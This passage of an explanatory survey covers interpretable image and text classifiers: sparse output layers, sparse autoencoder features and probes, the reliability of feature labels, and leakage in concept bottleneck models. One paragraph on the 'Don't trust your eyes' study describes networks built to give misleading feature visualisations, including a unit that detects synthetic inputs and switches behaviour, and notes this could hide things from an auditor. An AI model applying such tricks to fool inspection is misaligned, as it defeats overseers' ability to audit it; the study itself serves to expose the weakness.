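Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, made the formulas shorter still. Their models use an average of five features per class from a pool of 50. They first train the whole network with an extra term that rewards features for responding to different parts of an image. They then select 50 features, fit a sparse layer with the software from Wong and colleagues, freeze that layer, and retrain the extractor so that the features adapt to it.

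| Dataset | Dense layer, 2,048 features | Five of 50 features, before retraining | Five of 50 features, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 200 bird species | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

On ImageNet, retraining adds 28 percentage points without changing any weight in the short formulas, so the whole gain comes from the extractor, which nobody can read.

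The pool is kept small so that classes have to share features. With all 2,048 features available, five per class did even better on ImageNet (76.7%), but when the pool is large, many features end up serving a single class. A formula that recognises quills with a quill detector is short but explains nothing. With a pool of 50, the average feature serves 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and there may be no word for what 100 kinds of object have in common. In one bird model, some features matched colours or bill shapes that people had annotated, and others matched no particular attribute. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that matching every feature to a human concept is still difficult.

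Later versions simplified the weights. In *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), every class has exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and its score is their sum. An optimisation program chooses the features and assigns them to classes at the same time. It favours features that correlate with their classes, penalises pairs that correlate with the same classes, and prevents two classes from having the same five. This makes classes easy to compare. In one of these models, the formulas for Rottweilers and Dobermans differ only in features of the dogs' heads.

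Weights of 0 and 1 remove several of the problems with coefficients. No weight is negative, so readers can't mistake a correction for a protective effect, and they don't have to interpret the sizes of the weights. But a retrained extractor can do internally what the weights used to do. In the suppressor example above with channels $s + d$ and $d$, an extractor can subtract the second channel in an earlier layer and pass on $s$ as a single feature. The model still depends on the second channel, but its formula no longer shows this.

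A feature can also respond to two unrelated things. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (*MonoQPM*, 2026) trained five-feature models on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found features that responded to both. A term in the formula for the Western gull could therefore also rise for certain cars. They split each feature by grouping images according to which units inside the network were active along with it, then linked each class only to its own groups. This separated birds from cars perfectly in every type of network they tested.

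The split also made the models more useful, which is evidence that the mixing was real. Conformal prediction returns a list of possible classes that is guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88% on ImageNet, the split model's lists were on average 66% as long as the original's. ImageNet is not an artificial mixture, so features with several meanings seem to be common in ordinary five-term formulas too.

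### Sparse formulas on autoencoder units

A sparse autoencoder is another way to look for features with a single meaning. It is a small network that rewrites another network's activations, the values of its units at some layer, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

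Here $h$ contains the activations and $z$ the values of the autoencoder's units, which usually far outnumber the activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero, in some versions by keeping only the largest few. Each unit has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active units' columns, each multiplied by its unit's value. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, often with a penalty on the size of $z$. In one setup, the autoencoder has 16,384 units and only 64 can be active at a time.

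If each unit has one meaning, a sparse formula on these units should be easier to understand than one on ordinary deep features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether such formulas also predict better. They built probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a language model's activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They compared these probes with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations.

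Adding sparse probes to the standard methods did not help. When the researchers picked the best performer on validation data for each task, they chose a sparse probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The sparse probes also gave no meaningful gain when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

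In one of those failures, the formula had only one term. The task was to tell whether an English text contained the phrase "living room", and a single unit, described as "mentions of living rooms", did this almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). On French translations of the texts, its AUC was 0.64, because the unit did not respond to the French phrase at all. A reader of the formula would have had no reason to expect that.

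Sparse probes did help find faults in the data. One unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences often conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of those labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this single unit was more accurate than a probe with 128 units, which beat ordinary logistic regression. Another unit separated human from ChatGPT texts mainly by punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression could also expose both problems.

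A probe also differs from a sparse output layer because it shows only that some information is present in the activations, while the layer's terms determine the prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of this difference in an aircraft classifier. Blurring the image regions linked to selected autoencoder units weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing the units themselves had a much smaller effect and did not change the final predictions.

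### Would a second run give the same formula?

Deep features probably overlap a good deal. The dense ImageNet layer still classified 55% of photographs correctly without its ten largest weights per class, so much of the information must be in more than one place. Wong and colleagues say an advantage of the elastic net is that it tends to keep correlated features together, but a small ridge share does little to stop the lasso from choosing among them arbitrarily. The lasso made up 99% of the mix in their speed tests on a smaller image dataset. At that setting, the elastic net would still drop the second of the two features in the earlier example, which had a correlation of 0.95.

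The dictionary an autoencoder learns can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 units on the language model Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% in a smaller model. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Some features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) similarly reports that fewer than 4% of features in its autoencoders had a one-to-one match in a second run.

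*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links instability in these models to correlation among dictionary entries. Every method worked well on artificial data whose true dictionary entries were independent. When the entries shared a large component, standard autoencoders became severely unstable, and a version based on the elastic net reduced the instability.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more reassuring results. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, and an average feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of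 words. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

These experiments compare dictionaries, and a stable dictionary would not guarantee a stable formula. To test the formula, a researcher would have to keep the features fixed, refit the sparse layer on different samples of photographs or texts, and compare which features each fit selects, as Mullainathan and Spiess did with house prices. If the researcher also retrains the extractor or autoencoder, the comparison gets harder, because $f_{317}$ in one run has no particular connection to $f_{317}$ in the next. The researcher would first have to establish what each feature responds to.

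## Do the labels given to learned features describe them correctly?

To read a formula such as $0.9\,f_{317} + 0.6\,f_{1204}$, a person needs a description, called a label, of what each feature responds to. A label may be a few words or a picture. Somebody has to infer it from the feature's behaviour, and the inference can be wrong.

### How researchers make and test a label

The simplest way to label a feature is to run a large collection of texts or photographs through the network, pick out the ten or so that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common. For image networks, software can also generate a picture by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the feature's activation. More recently, researchers have had a language model read the strongly activating texts and write a short phrase describing what they share.

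*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as a hypothesis. Some labels predict which inputs activate a feature, and a researcher can test them on new inputs. Others predict what the feature contributes to the network's output, and testing them requires changing the feature's value and observing the output. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. It might, for example, be active on every angry restaurant review although the network never uses it to judge a review. The survey also recommends controls that suit the label. A feature labeled "past tense" should stay active when the researcher swaps one past-tense verb for another, but a feature labeled as a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced.

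### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose the bank adds customers' messages to its default model. A network turns each message into learned features, and the lasso keeps three of them (all the numbers are invented):

$$z = -2.9 + 0.5\,f_1 + 0.9\,f_2 - 0.7\,f_3$$

The table covers all 20,000 messages, one per customer. An analyst reads the ten with the highest values of $f_1$. All ten mention a wedding, so the analyst labels the feature "weddings".

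| Messages | Number | Value of $f_1$ | Customers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings, strongest activations | 50 | 2 | 5% |
| Weddings, weaker activations | 150 | 1 | 5% |
| Other large expenses, such as a new boiler | 800 | 1 | 10% |
| Weddings, feature inactive | 40 | 0 | 5% |
| Everything else | 18,960 | 0 | 5% |

The feature is active on 200 of the 240 messages about weddings (83%), which supports the label. But only 200 of the 1,000 messages that activate the feature (20%) are about weddings. The analyst couldn't have discovered this from the ten strongest examples, or even the strongest 50.

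Suppose a customer's boiler has broken down and the other two features are zero. The first term raises the predicted risk from 5.2% to 8.3%. A loan officer who trusts the label will look for a wedding in the message and find none. The positive weight also suggests that people getting married are bad risks, although they default no more often than everyone else. The weight is positive because of the messages about boilers and car repairs. If the bank replaced $f_1$ with a yes-or-no column for weddings, the column would predict almost nothing.

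One remedy is to write the label from the whole range of activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate bin for documents that don't activate it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is given a sample from across the bins and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then guesses the bins of 50 documents from the description, and the score is the rank correlation between its guesses and the true bins. The label "weddings" would score badly, because the model would put the messages about boilers in the inactive bin.

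### Different meanings in different texts

The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of activation levels. Bolukbasi's team at Google found this when they looked for meanings in BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which they call neurons. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

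*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested whether neurons show the same patterns in different collections of text, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the ones that activated some neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

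They also tried random directions, which combine all 768 neurons with arbitrary weights. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top ten sentences for these directions. A clear theme among the top ten sentences for a neuron, or any other direction, is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction to represent the theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a new collection supplies new neighbours. Annotators contributed too, since one reported a pattern for about half of the directions and another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction. Some meanings did hold up, since for about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs the word became steadily more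 common, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose.

They advised testing labels on several datasets, and some later work has done so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and found that each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of it. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. The 2026 survey lists later experiments that extend the comparison with random directions by randomising parts of the autoencoder or the language model under study. Heap and co-authors state in the title of one that automated interpretability metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers" (transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models).

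### GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023 Steven Bills and co-authors at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8.

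For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected sentences that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label. On average, 64% of the inputs that fitted a label activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fitted the label (the recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. Labels assigned to random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But among these 300, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

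Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The score used ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though it is wrong about 2001.

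Huang and colleagues then tested whether changing the neurons had the effect the labels implied. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their values from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In most of them, changing the neurons that GPT-4's labels singled out had about as much effect as changing random ones, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons that the researchers chose by measuring which ones tracked the concept had far more effect.

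The neurons, and not only the labels, may be partly responsible for this failure. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and the concepts seem to be spread over hundreds of neurons. They also object to writing labels in ordinary English. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They are more optimistic about labels written in a formal language, for example as short computer programs.

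Tests of labels for sparse autoencoder units now routinely include inputs that don't activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. *C²R* (2026) had a language model write labels for 128 units per autoencoder from 15 samples each, and a separate model predicted from each label whether 15 unseen samples would activate the unit. The judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human judges in 97.3% of cases, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because the match rate can be high when most cases have the same right answer. Both figures measure the reliability of the judge, not the accuracy of the labels.

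### Synthesised pictures

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that synthesised pictures of features can be unrelated to what a network does with photographs. Such pictures seem more trustworthy than written labels because no person or language model has to interpret anything to produce them.

Geirhos and colleagues started by building networks designed to make synthesised pictures of their units misleading. In one, they wired together six units so that the resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but the software that synthesises the pictures produced a doughnut for it. One of the six was a small classifier that detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic image and switched the behaviour accordingly. Doing this for every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method,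 which needed no classifier, made the pictures for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will ever be realistic.

They also checked a network that nobody had tampered with. If a picture for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The similarity was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

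Even perfect pictures of the inputs that activate a unit most and least may not show what the unit computes. Suppose a unit computes $0.9a + 0.1b$, where $a$ measures how feathery an image is and $b$ how clearly it shows a glass bottle, both from 0 to 1. The image that activates it most has a feather and a bottle, and the one that activates it least has neither. The same is true of a unit that computes $0.1a + 0.9b$, so a reader can't tell the two units apart from these images, even though a photograph with a feather and no bottle gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for neural networks in general and for several simpler families of functions. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that such pictures identify what a unit computes, but the pictures may still often be informative in practice.

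They recommend using these pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. For the "quill" class in the sparse ImageNet layer, the glass bottle in the picture would be a reason to test the network on photographs of quills without bottles.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched autoencoder units to concepts that people had marked in images. It then checked the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, to see whether the unit's activation changes with that attribute. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on this test.

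### Gaps in an autoencoder's features

A label can fit every input that activates a unit and still mislead, because the unit may be inactive on other inputs that the label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a unit in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". Instead, a unit that responds only to "short" was active and carried the information that the word starts with S. When the researchers removed the component carrying that information from the "short" unit, the unit no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

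A unit labelled "starts with S" can stay off for some words that start with S, such as *short*. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it results from the penalty that keeps most units at zero. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present. Two separate units would each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single unit pointing halfway between the directions can reproduce the same activations with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training favours the single unit and the "starts with S" unit switches off. This happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies a first letter S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

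Absorption gives a formula terms with exceptions that their labels don't show. Suppose the lasso keeps a unit labelled "US cities", but texts about New York activate a New York unit instead. Unless the lasso keeps that unit too, the formula treats New York as if it were not a US city. A label test can easily miss this, since every active input fits the label and few randomly chosen inactive texts mention New York. *DECODE* (2026) makes the same criticism of testing features one at a time, because each then appears to have a single meaning. The *C²R* results also fit this, since its training method is meant to reduce absorption but had no significant effect on label scores.

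### Correlated features mixed into one unit

Absorption gets worse as an autoencoder gets larger. A small autoencoder has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the reconstruction error instead of the penalty. If there are more features than units and the features are correlated, a unit can reduce the error by mixing two of them.

Their simplest experiment has one unit and two features with perpendicular directions of length 1. Feature 1 occurs alone in 20% of inputs, both features occur in 5%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Suppose the unit points at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. Without a penalty, the squared error is smallest when the unit captures as much as possible of the inputs' squared length, so the best angle maximises

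$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, so $\theta$ is about 13°. The unit then contains feature 2 at 24% of the strength of feature 1, which agrees with the "about ¼" that Chanin and colleagues measured. Like a principal component, the unit is a compromise between the two features. When they were negatively correlated, the unit included feature 2 with a negative sign.

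The mixing also affects the label. This unit is most active when both features are present, at 1.20 compared with 0.97 for feature 1 alone. An analyst who reads the strongest examples will see feature 2 in all of them and may name the unit after feature 2, although 80% of the inputs that activate the unit don't contain it.

To measure the problem in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained autoencoders, continued the training, and checked whether the old units lost part of what the new ones represented. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 units, the old units always lost more than chance would explain, and the effect was much larger in the smaller autoencoders. One new unit, which responded to stylesheets in web pages, mostly changed an old unit for the HTML attribute that links to them.

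Some autoencoders are trained in nested levels so that the first few units have to reconstruct the input on their own. This reduces absorption, but the inner levels behave like small autoencoders and mix more features. Giving them less weight in training improved several measures, though both problems remained. The experiments used at most 65,536 units and models of up to about two billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest models is unknown.

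### Accurate labels for features that don't recur

A unit can have an accurate label even if other training runs don't produce it. Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs and found that about 35% of the units in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Units that recurred in more runs had better labels on average. But one unit without a close match had a label that scored 0.91, describing articles and other common words in legal language. Its closest match in another run was a unit for punctuation and short connecting words, whose label scored 0.46.

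An analyst who repeated the procedure might therefore get a formula without the legal-language term, even though its label was correct. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat its units as the complete list of features the model uses.

Labels can also fail to distinguish features learned in the same run. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) concerns explanations that each describe many features. If a formula contained $0.8\,f_{12} - 0.5\,f_{90}$ and both features were labelled "numerical values", a reader could not say why one raises the score and the other lowers it. Huang and colleagues suggest how such a pair could arise, since one neuron may detect a number and another may compare two numbers.

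### Testing the label as a predictor

An analyst who wants to learn what predicts an outcome can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the label directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, use a method such as the lasso to select the units that predict an outcome, and have a language model label those units. They treat each label as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise or shock get more clicks". A language model can then mark which texts fit the label, and the analyst can check whether their outcomes differ from those of the other texts.

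They also prove a bound that connects the label to the unit. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the unit and texts that don't, and $S(\hat{Z})$ the same difference between texts that fit the label and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{text doesn't fit}],\ \Pr[\text{unit inactive}])}$$

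So a label that describes a predictive unit accurately enough must be predictive too. In the wedding example, customers whose messages activate the feature default 9% of the time, against 5% for the others, so $S(Z)$ is 4 percentage points. The label has a recall of 20%, and the bound allows $S(\hat{Z})$ to differ from $S(Z)$ by up to 84 points, which guarantees nothing. The actual $S(\hat{Z})$ is 0.2 points. Precision and recall would both have to exceed about 96% to guarantee that a label for this feature predicts anything. The labels that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 64% precision and 50% recall.

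Testing the labels directly is therefore more useful than relying on the guarantee. Movva and colleagues used their method to find predictors of clicks on news headlines, the party of speakers in the US Congress, and ratings in restaurant reviews. Of 60 labels, 45 were statistically significant predictors of the outcome, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. For example, Republican speakers were more likely to discuss illegal immigration, and reviewers who mentioned food safety gave lower ratings.

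A label that passes this test is useful even if it describes the unit badly, because the analyst can replace the unit in the formula with the label, as a yes-or-no feature in plain words. The feature can still be a proxy or pick up the effect of a confounder. For example, headlines that ask the reader a question got fewer clicks, but perhaps editors write them for less interesting stories. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the researcher name other variables, such as the story's topic, to take into account when selecting units.

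Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the success of this method is compatible with the disappointing results Kantamneni and colleagues got from autoencoder probes, because the two results concern different tasks. Autoencoders may be less effective for acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind, but they are especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. A researcher who wants to detect the phrase "living room" can train a classifier on examples of it, but one who wants to know why readers click on a headline doesn't yet know what to look for.

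## Does training a network on named concepts solve the problem?

In the last section, people labelled the learned features after training by guessing what each one responded to. With concept bottleneck models, people choose and name the features first, and training then pushes one unit of the network to match each named feature. If this works, the final formula contains terms such as "black wings" instead of $f_{317}$.

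### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept predictor $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into one score for each concept. The label predictor $f$ receives only those scores, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. To convert an ordinary network, a developer gives one of its layers as many units as there are concepts and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training examples but not in new inputs.

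Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. Here $f$ was a single linear layer, so each species had its own formula with 112 weights. The second was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten findings such as bone spurs, and $f$ was a small neural network.

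They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the marked concepts and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. On new cases, $f$ receives predicted scores, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts:

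$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training that ignores the concepts. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches sequential training.

| Training | Typical error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
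| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept models were as accurate as the ordinary network on X-rays and nearly as accurate on birds, where about 3% of their concept scores were wrong. These results suggest that a network can have a final formula made of plain words and lose little accuracy.

### Two species with black wings

The formula is only as clear as the scores that go into it. Take two invented species, A and B, that both have black wings and match on every other concept. True concepts can't distinguish them, so the best possible model would guess, and be right half the time. But suppose the network scores "black wings" at 0.91 for photographs of A and 0.97 for photographs of B. The final layer can then use

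$$\text{log-odds of B against A} = 100 \times (\text{black wings} - 0.94)$$

This gives −3 for a photograph of A and +3 for one of B, so the model gives the right species a 95% probability each time. Checking the concepts would reveal no error, because both scores are far above 0.5 and both birds have black wings. Yet the formula makes black wings look like strong evidence for B.

Researchers call this leakage because the score for a concept carries information beyond the concept. Joint training encourages leakage when it lowers the species error by more than it raises the weighted concept error. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 instead of 1 add an average of 0.06 to the concept error, while the species error falls from 0.69 to 0.05 (both measured by logarithmic loss). Joint training multiplies the concept error by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.01$, the value that Koh and colleagues used for birds,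 the increase of 0.06 adds only 0.0006 to the training loss.

Now suppose a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of A, sees that the wings are plainly black, and raises the score from 0.91 to 1. This correction is accurate, but it raises the log-odds to +6, so the model, which had correctly identified the bird as A, assigns a 99.8% probability to B.

Independent training avoids this particular failure. If $f$ learns from the true concept values, which are 1 for both species, it isn't trained to treat 0.91 differently from 0.97.

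### How much do concept scores leak?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how well the X-ray models predicted the grade from a single concept. Predictions from the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so a single score had evidently come to summarize the whole X-ray. Models trained independently or sequentially had about the same errors as predictions from the true values.

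Sequential training also leaks, although the last result made it look safe. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits as "is a 4" or "is a 5", using only images of other digits, so both concepts were always false. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones from those two scores alone. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) still describes sequential training as a compromise that mitigates leakage, because $g$ never sees the labels.

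A score between 0 and 1 for whether an image is a 4 also reflects how much the image resembles a 4. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a score that is always low can help to separate the digits.

Even meaningless concepts can leak information about an image. Mahinpei and colleagues also drew random boundaries through the space of images and labelled one side of each "true" and the other "false". The scores for 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% from the raw pixels. Reducing the scores to yes-or-no values lowered accuracy to 78%. So binary concepts leak less, but a long enough list of arbitrary ones still describes an image fairly well.

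### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues present correction as a main advantage of these models. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that score and get a new grade. In a simulation that replaced predicted findings with true ones, two corrections lowered the typical error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The correction changes only the model's input, and Koh and colleagues note that it doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the spur from the knee.

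Corrections worked best after independent training, where $f$ had learned from true concepts. With joint training and a small $\lambda$, replacing every score with the truth made the X-ray grades slightly worse. More surprisingly, corrections helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a small neural network, although both were equally accurate beforehand. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the last step to be a short formula, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

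Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) repeated the bird experiment in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* and counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
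| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the smallest $\lambda$ almost never predicted the concepts correctly, but it still identified the species correctly four times out of five. Replacing predicted concepts with the true ones made the joint and sequential models less accurate, and they still made mistakes after every concept had been corrected. The same replacement made the models with yes-or-no concepts more accurate.

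### Correlated concepts

Predicting the concepts one after another accounts for correlation between them. Suppose a network is unsure whether a blurred animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 50%. If it predicts them independently, it gives a 25% chance to an animal with both and 25% to one with neither. When a person confirms the fur, the probability of scales stays at 50%. In a sequential model, the prediction for scales depends on the answer for fur, so confirming the fur also rules out scales. Sequential prediction increased computing time per training pass about sevenfold in a test on hospital records and by about 60% on the bird data.

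Correlation also distorts the final weights when one concept's score absorbs part of another. Suppose the true rule adds up two concepts, $y = c_1 + c_2$, but the network's first score is $\hat{c}_1 = c_1 + 0.3\,c_2$, while its second is exact. The best formula on these scores is

$$y = 1.0\,\hat{c}_1 + 0.7\,\hat{c}_2$$

A reader will conclude that the second concept matters less, although the two matter equally. If both concepts are present, the formula correctly gives $1.3 + 0.7 = 2$. But if a person corrects the first score from 1.3 to 1, the result falls to 1.7.

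Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of mixing even when the concepts were independent in the data. Their label was positive if at least two of three signs were positive. Predictions based on the true values of two signs can be right at most 75% of the time, because the third sign decides the label whenever those two disagree. A joint model with only those two concepts passed 90%, so its scores must have carried information about the missing sign. The first concept also looked more important in their models than it was. In a related test, forcing the scores to be uncorrelated did not fix the problem, since uncorrelated scores can still carry information about each other.

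### Concepts that a language model chooses

Marking 112 concepts on thousands of photographs takes a lot of labor. Label-free CBM, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this hand labeling. A language model lists visual concepts for each class. The method then adds a layer with one unit per listed concept to an existing network and trains it on targets from CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image. The final layer is sparse and linear, like the ones that earlier researchers fitted to unnamed features.

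Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that some of the listed concepts, such as "loud music", can't appear in a photograph. A more basic problem, which An Yan and colleagues noticed in 2023, is that with enough concepts, a randomly chosen list predicts almost as well as a carefully chosen one. Srivastava and colleagues prove a version of this for a layer with random, untrained weights.

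A small case shows why it holds. Suppose a network has two deep features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best classifier uses $z_1 - z_2$. Somebody makes two "concepts" with arbitrary weights and names them "curved beak" and "loud music":

$$\text{curved beak} = 0.3z_1 + 1.1z_2 \qquad \text{loud music} = -0.8z_1 + 0.5z_2$$

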